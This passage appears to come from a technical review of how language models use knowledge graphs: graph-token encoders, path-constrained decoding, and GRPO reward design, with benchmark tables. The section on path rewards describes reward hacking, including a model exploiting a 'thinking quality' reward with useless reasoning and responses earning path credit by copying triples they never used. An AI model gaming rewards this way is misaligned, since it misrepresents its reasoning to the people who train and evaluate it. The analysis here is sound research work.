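Question answering over a knowledge graph needs particular facts, and a single pooled vector can easily blur them. *LightPROF* (Ao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives each reasoning path its own token. To find these paths, a small classifier first predicts how many hops the question needs. A program then collects the relation paths of up to that length, a language model ranks them, and the program follows the best ones in the graph. For the Titanic question, the three triples from Titanic to Canada would become one token.

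To encode a triple's structure, the system adds the vectors for its subject and relation and subtracts the vector for its object. The subtraction preserves direction, because adding all three vectors would give (Titanic, director, James Cameron) and (James Cameron, director, Titanic) the same encoding. An encoder then combines the structure of the whole path with the text of its entities and relations, and a two-layer projector produces the token. Training updates only the encoder and projector, and the language model stays frozen.

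With Llama 3 8B, LightPROF scored 83.8 on WebQSP and 59.3 on CWQ, compared with 66.8 and 48.9 for the same model without a graph. The ablation gives these Hits@1 scores:

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.77 | 59.26 |
| Without the structural part | 82.36 | 58.05 |
| Without training the encoder | 80.37 | 55.63 |
| With random paths | 53.44 | 46.84 |

Finding the right paths matters far more than encoding their structure, which adds less than 1.5 points. The last row is also the best evidence that the model gets information from the vectors, since it receives the paths only in that form. The model performed worse with random paths than with no graph.

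The paper's comparison with other systems is less convincing. Ao and colleagues chose graph-based systems that don't train the language model and call this fair, but they had trained LightPROF's encoder and projector on the benchmarks' own questions.

### Structure-aware alignment tuning

Vectors from a graph encoder don't naturally resemble a language model's word vectors. In *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) try to align the two before any instruction tuning. Their method, SAT, predicts missing facts, such as the object of (Charles Dickens, influenced by, ?).

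The alignment stage pairs each entity with the first paragraph of its Wikipedia page. If H holds the entity vectors and D the paragraph vectors, both with N rows and d columns, then

Λ = (H × Dᵀ) × exp(τ)

is an N-by-N table of similarities, where τ is a scaling parameter. Training raises the similarities on the diagonal, where an entity meets its own paragraph, relative to the rest. A parallel exercise matches whole subgraphs with documents. In the tuning stage, the graph encoder and Llama 2 7B are frozen, and only a two-layer adapter between them learns.

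SAT's first answer was correct 38.6% of the time on FB15k-237N, a subset of Freebase, against 29.9% for the best earlier method tested. On CoDeX-S, drawn from Wikidata, the figures were 45.3% and 34.9%. On the larger FB15k-237, SAT trailed a specialised graph network, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.354 against 0.376. This metric gives partial credit when the correct answer is lower in the list.

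The ablation used a related task, judging whether a given triple is true. Removing either kind of alignment or the graph itself lowered the F1 score. Two-hop subgraphs worked best, and larger ones did worse. Describing entities by name only, instead of with paragraphs, lowered SAT's first-answer accuracy on FB15k-237N to 35.1%, while attaching the wrong paragraph to a tenth of the entities lowered it to 32.8%. SAT also performed worse on graphs it hadn't trained on, which is a drawback for anyone whose graph changes often.

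### GTEval: changing the instruction

If a model understands a graph token as a description of something, it should be able to follow different instructions about it. *GTEval*, the test introduced in *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models*, checks this on six published models that sort nodes into classes, mostly research papers by subject. It keeps the graph tokens and changes the instruction in four ways, with ten wordings of each:

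- Rephrasing keeps the meaning. The score is ordinary accuracy.
- Relabelling replaces the class names, for example merging "Machine Learning" into "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The score is accuracy with the new names.
- Reversing asks for the least probable class. The score covers only nodes the model had classified correctly, and is the share for which it no longer gives the true class.
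- Randomising replaces the task with nonsense about ducks planning a concert, followed by the usual list of classes. The score is the share of outputs that name no class.

These are the mean scores across each model's datasets:

| Model | Original | Rephrased | Relabelled | Reversed | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA | 84.29 | 81.54 | 13.52 | 2.70 | 3.03 |
| InstructGLM | 82.44 | 56.42 | Invalid | 14.63 | Invalid |
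| GraphGPT | 53.96 | 44.14 | 36.49 | 47.61 | 82.37 |
| TEA-GLM | 47.47 | 35.73 | 35.28 | 55.52 | 60.31 |
| GOFA | 69.98 | 68.74 | 74.56 | 3.00 | 4.13 |
| GraphTranslator | 26.59 | 16.02 | 20.90 | 70.71 | 91.11 |

InstructGLM's accuracy fell by 26 points when the same task was worded differently. On two of its three datasets, accuracy also varied across wordings, with standard deviations of about 20 points. The model had evidently learned to use the tokens in combination with particular phrases.

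Rephrasing the instruction lowered LLaGA's score by less than three points, a smaller drop than InstructGLM's. But when asked for the least likely class, LLaGA still gave the true one 97.3% of the time. It had learned to turn a vector into a class name almost regardless of the question. A model that understood both the token and the instruction would keep its answer when only the wording changed, which InstructGLM failed to do, and change it when the meaning changed, which LLaGA rarely did.

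High scores in the last two columns are weaker evidence because any wrong or irrelevant output counts as a success. GraphTranslator scores highest there and has the lowest accuracy on the original task. Responding to the nonsense about ducks with a class name is also somewhat reasonable, because the prompt still lists the classes, so the reversed instruction is the fairer test of LLaGA.

The tokens hold information about the graph. When the researchers rewired the links around each node, LLaGA's average accuracy on two datasets fell from 89.8% to 54.4%. The accuracy of GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, which also receive the text of the paper each node represents, hardly changed, so they were probably answering from the text.

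Extra tuning on rephrased and relabelled instructions raised LLaGA's relabelled score from 15.7 to 89.9 on the three datasets tested, but didn't help with the other two changes. Its reversed score fell from 2.7 to 1.6, and it now answered every nonsense instruction with a class. GraphGPT's relabelled score rose from 36.5 to 57.9, but its reversed score fell from 47.6 to 27.7.

Models that read the graph as text handled altered instructions much better but were less accurate on the task. GPT-3.5, given only a paper's text, scored 89.6 on reversed instructions and 97.5 on nonsense ones, but its accuracy was 66.8%, compared with about 85% for LLaGA on the same datasets. GPT-4o reached 70.1% on Cora, where LLaGA scored 87.5%. But neither GPT model was trained on the task. In the comparison by Wang, Dai and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on text slightly outscored LLaGA at classifying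 nodes. Tuning can therefore explain most of the accuracy gap without any advantage from graph tokens.

### Tokens that hardly differ

Di Francesco and colleagues found a more basic failure on knowledge graph questions, where G-Retriever's token was almost the same whatever graph it was supposed to represent. They compared tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Across three benchmarks and several encoders and language models, the average similarity between tokens for different inputs was 0.985 to 0.998. Before the projector, the average was only 0.42 to 0.69.

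The logistic function in the projector helps explain this. It maps small positive and negative numbers to values close to 0.5, so it turns (0.1, −0.1) into about (0.525, 0.475) and (−0.1, 0.1) into about (0.475, 0.525). Vectors that pointed in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, now point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.995. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because the loss rewards correct answers and the model can get those from the text version of the graph.

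These are the results on WebQSP, where rerunning an unchanged model could shift the score by about a point:

| Input to G-Retriever | Hit |
|---|---|
| Normal | 70.33 |
| Token from another question | 69.41 |
| Average token for every question | 68.49 |
| Learned constant in place of the graph encoder, retrained | 71.25 |
| Normal token, text version of the graph removed | 41.34 |

A constant vector that never depended on a graph did as well as the graph encoder, while removing the text lowered the score by 29 points. Replacing the token with zeros lowered scores by at least 59 points on every benchmark. The model needed some nonzero vector in that position, much as it might need a familiar opening instruction, but any graph information in the vector gave no measurable benefit. Tokens from three later methods were just as uniform on WebQSP, including one version with 100 tokens per graph.

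Other studies had already raised doubts about the graph encoder's contribution. Xu and colleagues replaced the graph neural network with a simple network that ignores links. Average accuracy at classifying nodes rose from about 68% to 76%, mainly because of gains on two graphs whose linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, Petkar and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about fictional subway systems, so no model could answer from memory. Models with a graph encoder did no better at reasoning about routes than models with an ordinary trained prompt vector.

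Making the tokens differ doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. Di Francesco and colleagues trained the encoder separately, froze it, changed the projector's function and added a second vector as a general prompt. On WebQSP, similarity between tokens fell to 0.142, but the score barely changed, at 69.90. On questions about objects in pictures, substituting the wrong graph now lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, so the model was using the token. But its accuracy with the right graph was 72.5%, down from 81.4% for the original system. With a smaller Qwen model, the same method raised the WebQSP score from 57.1 to 65.8, although substituting the wrong graph lowered it by only 2.1 points.

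*Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a different remedy, a second loss that trains the model to preserve enough information to reconstruct the graph. This loss targets what the tokens contain, but a test with swapped graphs would still be needed to show whether the model's answers depend on that information.

### Short inputs and unreadable evidence

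Learned vectors can make prompts much shorter. On WebQSP, LightPROF averaged 224 input tokens per request, against 6,400 for StructGPT, an earlier text-based system that also makes several requests per question. LightPROF used about 98% fewer input tokens in total but took only 30% less time. The saving is smaller against concise text prompts, such as Mavromatis and Karypis's path prompts, which had a median of 357 tokens on two-hop WebQSP questions. Most of the shortening comes from retrieval. Writing out an average WebQSP graph takes 100,627 tokens, and G-Retriever's retrieval step cuts that to 610 before any vector replaces the text.

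Users can't read the evidence in a graph token. If a text prompt gives Queensland as Cameron's birthplace, anyone can find the mistake, but a graph token is 4,096 numbers, none of which means "Queensland". The developer can keep a list of the triples that went into the encoder, but the list doesn't show which of them the vector still encodes after averaging and projection. A model could cite a triple from the list that the vector doesn't encode and still get a perfect score for evidence faithfulness.

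In Liu and colleagues' Dickens example, GPT-4 was given the subgraph as text and answered that Paul Auster and Leo Tolstoy had influenced Dickens. The error is easy to trace because the prompt stated that Dickens had influenced them. SAT received vectors for five nodes and correctly answered "William Shakespeare", although no triple in the text version contains that fact. SAT may have inferred the answer from patterns in the graph or recalled it from Llama's training, but a reader can't tell which from the vectors.

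Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, recover part of the lost information with an encoder whose output is a sum of separate terms, one for each node. The contribution of node j is

f(xⱼ) × Σᵢ ρ(1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ)) / nᵢⱼ

where xⱼ is the node's text vector, dᵢⱼ its distance from node i, and nᵢⱼ the number of nodes at that distance from i. Training determines the functions f and ρ. Because nothing mixes the nodes' vectors before the sum, each contribution is exact.

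On a biomedical benchmark with multi-hop retrieval, this encoder's first answer was correct 29.3% of the time. Two standard encoders scored 28.2% and 29.1%, but the best encoder scored 34.1%, so choosing an encoder that can be inspected can reduce accuracy. The scores are also a poor guide to which nodes to delete. When Kor Sade and colleagues kept only the 25 highest-scoring nodes, accuracy fell to 21.2%, because low-scoring nodes often connected the important ones. The scores show only each node's share of the vector, and the language model may not use that vector, answering instead from the text beside it, as G-Retriever's did.

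## Training models to produce paths that exist in the graph

Anyone can check a path written in words against the graph, which is impossible with a graph token. But a language model writes a path one token at a time, and ordinary decoding doesn't stop it from inventing a fact, such as a birthplace, that isn't in the graph. Developers with access to the weights have tried training the model to plan a search, blocking tokens that would take the path outside the graph, and rewarding paths that match the graph.

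### Planning a search, then looking it up

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, trained Llama 2 7B both to plan the graph search and to answer from its results, in a system named RoG. The model first writes three relation paths for the question, such as director → born in → located in. A program follows each path through the graph from Titanic and collects every chain of triples that fits. The same model then reads those chains and writes an answer with an explanation. Because the paths name only relations, they still work after the facts change. If an editor corrects Cameron's birthplace, the same path retrieves the corrected version.

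The probability of answer a to question q, given graph G, is a sum over all possible plans z:

P(a | q, G) = Σ_z P(a | q, z, G) × P(z | q)

There are too many plans to sum over, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

log P(a | q, G) ≥ E_{z∼Q}[log P(a | q, z, G)] − KL(Q(z) ‖ P(z | q))

Q is the distribution of good plans. The first term trains the model to answer from the chains that good plans retrieve, and the second trains it to propose those plans. Nobody labelled the good plans by hand. RoG's training data counts every shortest relation path from the question's entity to the answer as good and weights them all equally. If Z* is the set of those paths, the planning loss is

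L_plan = −(1 / |Z*|) × Σ_{z∈Z*} log P(z | q)

Suppose the graph lists Cameron as both director and producer of Titanic. Two equally short plans then reach Canada, one through each relation. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, the loss is −½ (ln 0.40 + ln 0.10), or about 1.61. The loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when each plan has a probability of 0.50, so training teaches the model to look up the producer half the time for questions about the director. If the graph also recorded Canada as a filming location, the model would learn only that one-hop shortcut.

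RoG's published Hits@1 was 85.7 on WebQSP and 62.6 on CWQ. Gao, Lei and colleagues reran it for *Reward on Path* (2026) and got 78.3 and 53.7, or 81.9 and 59.2 on the looser Hit score. Both the planning and answering steps matter. Returning every entity that the plans reach, without the answering step, gave higher recall than the full system on both benchmarks, but precision on CWQ fell from 57.7% to 18.9%. The RoG paper also concludes that random paths are worse than none. That was true on WebQSP, where F1 was 35.2 with random paths and 49.7 with none, but on CWQ random paths did slightly better (37.6 against 33.8).

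The tuned planner can also help a black-box model. Giving ChatGPT the chains retrieved using RoG's plans raised its Hits@1 from 66.8 to 81.5 on WebQSP and from 39.9 to 52.7 on CWQ.

RoG doesn't guarantee that its plans exist in the graph. The model writes them freely, and if no chain in the graph fits, the lookup returns nothing. The model also writes the final explanation as free text. In introducing their later system, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis by other researchers that found 33% hallucination errors in RoG's reasoning.

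One of RoG's examples shows that such labels need care. The question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. RoG followed the graph to Busch Stadium, the expected answer. ChatGPT answered Sportsman's Park, which the paper presents as a hallucination, but the St. Louis Cardinals did play there in 1946, so the answer would be correct if the question is about that season.

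### Blocking every token that would leave the graph

The later system, graph-constrained reasoning (GCR), makes it impossible to write a path that the graph lacks. Before the model writes anything, a program collects every path within a set number of hops of the question's entity. It writes each path as a string, splits the strings into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, or trie, which keeps shared beginnings only once. With a limit of two hops, the running example gives this tree:

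```
Titanic → director → James Cameron
                       ├─ born in → Ontario
                       └─ birth year → 1954
```

As the model writes a path w, the program checks each possible next token against the tree:

C(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) = 1 if the tokens so far, with wᵢ added, begin a stored path, and 0 otherwise

The probability of writing path w and then answer a is

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) × Πᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

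Suppose the model has written "Titanic → director → James Cameron" and each relation name is one token:

| Next token | Model's probability | C | Product | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nationality | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| born in | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| birth year | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The model's top option is removed because the graph has no nationality for Cameron. The formula leaves out the rescaling, which doesn't change the order of the options at this step. If the model continues with "born in", the only token that can follow is Ontario, even if the model's weights favour Toronto.

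Luo and colleagues limited paths to two hops for both WebQSP and CWQ, so their tree index could not have held the three-hop path to Canada. The constraint also applies only to the path, and the model then writes a provisional answer without it. The model could end its path at Ontario and supply the last step, "Canada", from its weights, and the response would still count as a correct answer with a grounded path.

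Luo and colleagues stopped at two hops because accuracy on WebQSP peaked there, and they think longer paths added noise. Storage wasn't the reason, since an average index took 0.5 MB at two hops and still only 7.5 MB at four. WebQSP questions need at most two hops, so the result is weak evidence about CWQ, where some questions need four. Luo and colleagues suggest splitting complex questions into shorter steps and building a small tree for each step.

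GCR uses two models. An open model, tuned on question-and-path pairs, generates ten constrained paths, each with a provisional answer. An untuned general model, accessed through an API, then produces the final answer from all ten. With Llama 3.1 8B generating the paths and GPT-4o-mini answering, the published Hit scores were 92.2 on WebQSP and 75.8 on CWQ. When Gao and colleagues reran GCR with GPT-4o answering, it scored 86.9 and 64.6.

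On CWQ, the constraint raised the faithful reasoning ratio from 48.1% to 100% but barely changed Hit. It corrected the written paths without making many more answers correct. On WebQSP, removing the constraint also lowered Hit.

### Paths that exist but don't help

Luo and colleagues also swapped the model that writes the paths, keeping the constraint on and ChatGPT as the answering model. These are the results on WebQSP, with ChatGPT's score from the question alone for comparison:

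| Model that writes the paths | Preparation | Hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction only | 28.25 | 10.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Worked examples in the prompt | 41.13 | 13.14 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Tuned | 87.48 | 60.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned | 92.74 | 73.14 |
| None | – | 59.3 | 43.5 |

A tuned model with 0.5B parameters scored more than twice as high as an untuned 70B model. Every model in the table could produce only paths that exist in the graph, so the difference can't come from invented facts. The untuned models evidently chose real paths that had little to do with the question. ChatGPT scored lower with the 70B model's paths than with no paths, so real but irrelevant facts can make answers worse.

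The tuned models had learned what relevant paths look like on these particular benchmarks. Their 209,909 training examples came from the training questions of WebQSP and CWQ, which use many of the same relations as the test questions. Tuning the 0.5B model took only about three and a half hours on two GPUs. As in RoG, the targets were shortest paths, which could teach the models shortcuts.

Both models in GCR contribute to its accuracy. With ChatGPT as the general model that gives the final answer, the full system had an F1 of 73.2 on WebQSP. Without the tuned open model, ChatGPT received every two-hop path, and F1 fell to 52.9. Without the general model, the tuned model's provisional answers became final, and F1 fell to 57.0. Removing the general model lowered precision from 80.0% to 58.0% but recall only from 76.9% to 70.1%, so the general model mainly discarded wrong candidates. On CWQ,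 F1 fell from 60.9 to 37.5 without the tuned model and to 39.4 without the general model.

A path can exist in the graph and still be irrelevant, because the tree holds everything near the question's entity and the constraint checks only that the path is in the tree. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents, GCR wrote a true path from her to a government position she held, and then to that position's jurisdiction, Queensland. The correct answer was South Brisbane, her electoral district. GCR was also asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph didn't contain the actor, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow".

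A correct answer can come from a path that doesn't establish it. When asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Each step is true, but parents of the same child aren't necessarily married. The same two relations could also lead to a former partner, or back to Ferguson himself.

Gao and colleagues measured how common this is by comparing each system's first path with the one in the benchmark's own database query. GCR's path matched 72.0% of the time on WebQSP and 54.4% on CWQ, while RoG's matched 62.3% and 45.1% of the time. Some of the other paths may have been sound alternatives, so these figures may understate how often the paths were relevant. Still, although all of GCR's paths exist in the graph, its first path differed from the reference almost half the time on CWQ.

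The constraint carries over easily to a new graph, because a developer only has to build a new tree. Without further tuning, GCR raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 91% to 94% on commonsense questions and from 75% to 79% on medical ones. Each test had only 100 questions, so these gains amount to three and four more correct answers.

### How GRPO works

RoG and GCR learn by imitating paths that a program chose. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most recent work on graphs uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how good a response should be. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves the memory this second model needs by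 comparing each response with others to the same prompt.

The model writes a group of responses to one question, and each gets a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four responses are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then maximises, averaged over all tokens,

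min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, making a token more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, which keeps each update small. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, as in the derivation of DPO.

If all four responses are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason, *KG-Hopper* (2026), which trains small open models to search a graph, drops one-hop questions after an initial phase. It also leaves retrieved triples out of the loss so the model doesn't learn to reproduce them.

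### Explore-on-Graph

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, argue that imitation confines a model to the patterns in its training data. Their system, EoG, starts with imitation all the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote long chains of reasoning over supplied graphs, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B trained on the ones that passed a filter. A first round of GRPO then rewarded the F1 of the final answer. A second round added a reward for the path:

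R = F1 + α × (reference triples mentioned in the reasoning / all reference triples)

A triple counts as mentioned if its subject, relation and object all appear somewhere in the reasoning text. If a response to the Titanic question mentions the first two triples in full but never contains "located in", its path score is 2/3. Where a benchmark had no reference paths, a program searched for paths from the question's entities to the answer, and a language model removed the ones that didn't fit the question.

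Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models the same instructions, questions and graphs. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Model | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA | QALD-10 | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5 | 67.6 | 85.4 | 50.4 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.8 | 65.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation only | 74.5 | 62.1 | 88.2 | 48.7 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full EoG | 81.3 | 77.9 | 90.6 | 61.9 | 84.3 |

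EoG came first on all five benchmarks, by 10 points or more on CWQ and QALD-10 and by about one on 2WikiMultihop. But it had trained on this kind of question with rewards based on the answer keys, whereas the closed models had only a prompt. Some of its lead on CWQ could come from learning what that benchmark's expected answers look like, including their faults. The closed models date from 2025, and their vendors have since replaced them with stronger ones.

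Reinforcement learning seems to help most on long paths. On CWQ questions of four or more hops, EoG's Hit was 76.8 and GCR's was 47.7, compared with 79.1 and 71.9 on two-hop questions. GCR's index ends after two hops, so its steep decline is expected.

The ablation separates the rewards, although its CWQ figures appear to come from the Qwen version and its WebQSP figures from the Llama version:

| Version | CWQ: Hit / F1 | WebQSP: Hit / F1 |
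|---|---|---|
| Full EoG | 82.6 / 73.9 | 92.8 / 81.3 |
| Without the path reward | 81.5 / 70.8 | 90.2 / 77.3 |
| With Hit instead of F1 as the answer reward | 62.7 / 51.4 | 65.5 / 56.2 |
| Without the imitation stage | 70.3 / 63.1 | 75.9 / 65.8 |

The path reward added 3 to 4 points of F1. The answer reward added more, about 10 points for Qwen on CWQ, where imitation alone gave an F1 of 60.3. In the third row, where the model was rewarded for Hit, Hit itself fell by 20 points or more, to below the level that imitation alone reached. Rewarding Hit might lead a model to list too many answers and lose F1, but it should not lower Hit that much. Training may have gone wrong in that run, so the row is weak evidence for using F1 as the reward.

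### Rewarding the right path

A reward based on the answer gives a sound path and a shortcut the same score if both reach the answer. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the paths "nationality" and "sibling → nationality" both reach the right country, but only the second follows the question. They tested whether ranking paths by the F1 of the entities they reach would identify the reference path among several that reach an answer. On CWQ, this method ranked the reference path first only 22.2% of the time.

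Their system, RoP, learns a score s for each path instead. Earlier methods label every path that reaches the answer as correct. RoP groups the paths that reach the same answer and requires only that the group as a whole score well. The group's prediction is

ŷ = Σᵢ ωᵢ × σ(sᵢ), with ωᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and its loss is −ln ŷ. Suppose the path through Cameron's birthplace has a score of 2 and the filming-location shortcut has −1. The weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, ŷ is about 0.85 and the loss is 0.16. If the shortcut had to count as correct on its own, the average loss over the two paths would be 0.72, and training would push the shortcut's score up.

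A second term penalises a path for reaching wrong entities, in proportion to

ξ = 1 − (correct entities reached / all entities reached)

Much of Titanic's filming took place in Mexico. If the graph listed both Canada and Mexico as filming locations, the shortcut would reach both countries and have a ξ of 0.5, while the birthplace path would have a ξ of 0. If the graph listed only Canada, both paths would have a ξ of 0, and the scorer would have to learn from other questions that "born" is unrelated to filming locations.

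The learned score ranked the reference path first on 71.8% of the CWQ questions, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o. These were questions from the training set, which gave the learned score an advantage. Gao and colleagues then used it to train Llama 3.1 8B to propose relation paths, first by imitation and then with GRPO. In the GRPO stage, a path that reaches no correct answer earns nothing, and any other path earns σ(s). These are the F1 scores with GPT-4o answering:

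| Training of the path model | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation weighted by the learned score | 80.8 | 61.5 |
| The same, then GRPO rewarding any path that reaches an answer | 80.6 | 61.0 |
| The same, then GRPO rewarding answer F1 | 80.9 | 60.4 |
| The same, then GRPO with the learned score | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| GRPO with the learned score, no imitation | 44.9 | 37.2 |

GRPO helped only when the reward distinguished among the paths that reach an answer, and then by just over a point. RoP's first path matched the reference 83.1% of the time on WebQSP and 68.6% on CWQ, well above GCR. Choosing better paths therefore improved the reasoning more than the answers.

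### Earning a path reward without better reasoning

EoG's path reward checks whether the wording of the reference triples appears in a response, not whether the reasoning is valid. A response can earn the full reward by copying the supplied subgraph into its reasoning, since the subgraph usually contains the reference triples. It can also do so with the triples in the wrong order, or while stating that James Cameron was not born in Ontario. Sound reasoning can lose reward if it words a relation differently from the graph. For example, "was born in" doesn't match Freebase's name for the birthplace relation, "people.person.place_of_birth".

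Some evidence suggests that EoG did not learn to copy wholesale. Adding the path reward made its responses on CWQ 26% shorter, whereas copying would have made them longer. The responses also covered more of the reference triples (72.3%, against 68.9% with the answer reward alone), but the path reward measures almost the same thing as coverage, so coverage would have risen whether or not the reasoning improved.

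Rewards for mentioning the entities on a path are easy to get wrong. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 14B on multiple-choice medical questions generated from a graph. They first rewarded "thinking quality", but the model learned to exploit this with useless chains of reasoning. Their final version gives 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It adds up to 1.5 for mentioning the entities on the reference path, with a bonus for mentioning at least two and a penalty for repetition. By that formula, a wrong answer that mentions every entity scores 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 for a right answer that mentions none.

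*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) closes that loophole by paying the path reward only when the answer is correct. Here are the GRPO advantages for four responses to the Titanic question, with 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a full path:

| Response | Answer reward only | Path reward added | Path reward only if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canada", full path | +1.00 | +1.34 | +1.35 |
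| "Canada", no path | +1.00 | +0.45 | +0.58 |
| "United States", full path | −1.00 | −0.45 | −0.96 |
| "United States", no path | −1.00 | −1.34 | −0.96 |

In the last column, a wrong answer no longer earns any reward for its path. The drawback is that the path reward now depends on the answer key. Nguyen and colleagues found that models can write a path with no factual or logical errors and still get the answer wrong. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) examined 50 failures, and the largest group had followed a correct reasoning process. Some of those answers may have been marked wrong only because they used a different name from the answer key. Such responses would earn nothing for their reasoning, and faulty labels in WebQSP and CWQ would make this more common.

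Kansal and Jha's model reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for a version that only imitated worked solutions. The gain was largest on five-hop questions (11.1 points), although the model had trained on paths of three hops at most. It also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the longest questions. But its highest score, 89.3%, was on five-hop questions, so those may have been easier than their length suggests, perhaps because a longer path puts more clues into the question. The model also differed from the imitation-only version in using both reinforcement learning and the path reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

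In that experiment the model answered from its weights, without a subgraph, so the reward strengthened its recall of medical facts rather than its use of supplied ones. A model can hardly combine facts it doesn't have, and Fonseka and Jha (2026), in *Repair Before Reinforce*, found that reinforcement learning brought larger and steadier gains after they first corrected the individual facts a model was getting wrong.

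A model can earn even a reward that requires a correct answer by recalling "Canada" from memory and writing the three triples without using them. RoG and RoP are less vulnerable to this because a program executes their paths, and an invented relation retrieves nothing. A developer could also train on edited graphs. For example, if the graph gives Cameron's birthplace as Queensland and only "Australia" earns the answer reward, the model has to read the supplied facts to do well.

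## Do tuned open models use graphs more faithfully than black-box APIs?

The argument for tuning an open-weight model, instead of prompting a closed one through an API, depends on five premises:

1. Failures come from how models use the graph, not from what the retriever finds.
2. Training can change how a model uses the graph.
3. The change carries over to new graphs, relations and wordings.
4. Prompting, structured output or managed fine-tuning can't do the same for an API model.
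5. The published comparisons are fair.

Even if training works as hoped, an API model could still match the tuned open model, so the choice between them depends most on whether the premise about API alternatives is true.

### Retrieval or reading

Canedo's API models scored close to zero when the answer path was missing and the prompt restricted them to the supplied facts. Training them to read graphs would not have provided the missing facts. The study's two benchmarks also suggest that the graph's contents matter. On LC-QuAD 2.0, where nearly all the subgraphs held the answers, the models' F1 was 0.710 with a graph and 0.231 without one. On QALD-10, where most subgraphs lacked some of the answers, F1 was 0.270 with a graph and 0.427 without. Part of that reversal comes from the prompts, which allowed the models to answer from memory only when they had no graph.

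Training can improve how a model retrieves facts as well as how it uses them. RoG's tuned model plans the search and GCR's tuned model picks the paths, so a higher score may come from finding better facts rather than from using them better.

One experiment, in *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does isolate reading by giving six models nearly identical prompts and the same paths, which RoG's planner retrieved for WebQSP questions. RoG's tuned Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 70.3, compared with 61.3 for GPT-4 and 41.0 for the standard chat version of Llama 2 7B. The choice of model clearly matters, but some of the difference comes from how the models format and word their answers. The chat version's list of answers matched the answer key exactly for only 7.5% of questions, against 45.8% for the tuned model, which had learned WebQSP's answer wording by training on it.

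### Context-parametric inversion

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on questions with supplied facts can make it rely more on such facts at first, but the effect may not last. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three general instruction datasets and tested them during training with prompts that contradicted what the models had learned before. The prompts included altered biographies of real people, invented world events and famous quotations that had to end with a different word.

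On one of the datasets, Llama 2's reliance on the supplied context rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The decline began well before the end of the first pass through the training data, while the model's scores on standard benchmarks were still rising.

Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples in which the context repeats something the model already knows. Take two training examples that both supply the answer in the prompt. One is about an invented drug, so the model can find the answer only in the prompt. The other is about James Cameron's birthplace, which the model has in its weights. With the usual training loss, each example pushes up the raw score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. With made-up probabilities:

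| Stage of training | Invented drug: p | Push | Cameron: p | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Later | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Early in tuning, the drug example influences the model most, and the model can improve on it only by attending to the supplied facts. Later, the Cameron example has more influence, and the model can improve on it by drawing on what it associates with Cameron's name. Attention shares add up to 1, so more attention to the name leaves less for the supplied facts. Goyal and colleagues prove that this happens in a one-layer model under simplifying assumptions. In Llama, attention to the context also rose and then fell, but they don't claim this proves the same cause.

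Their experiments rule out some simpler explanations. The decline on questions about altered capitals persisted when the researchers removed every training example that mentioned a country or capital, and when they kept only the examples that came with a context. Even training on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer word for word, produced the decline. But the decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the context.

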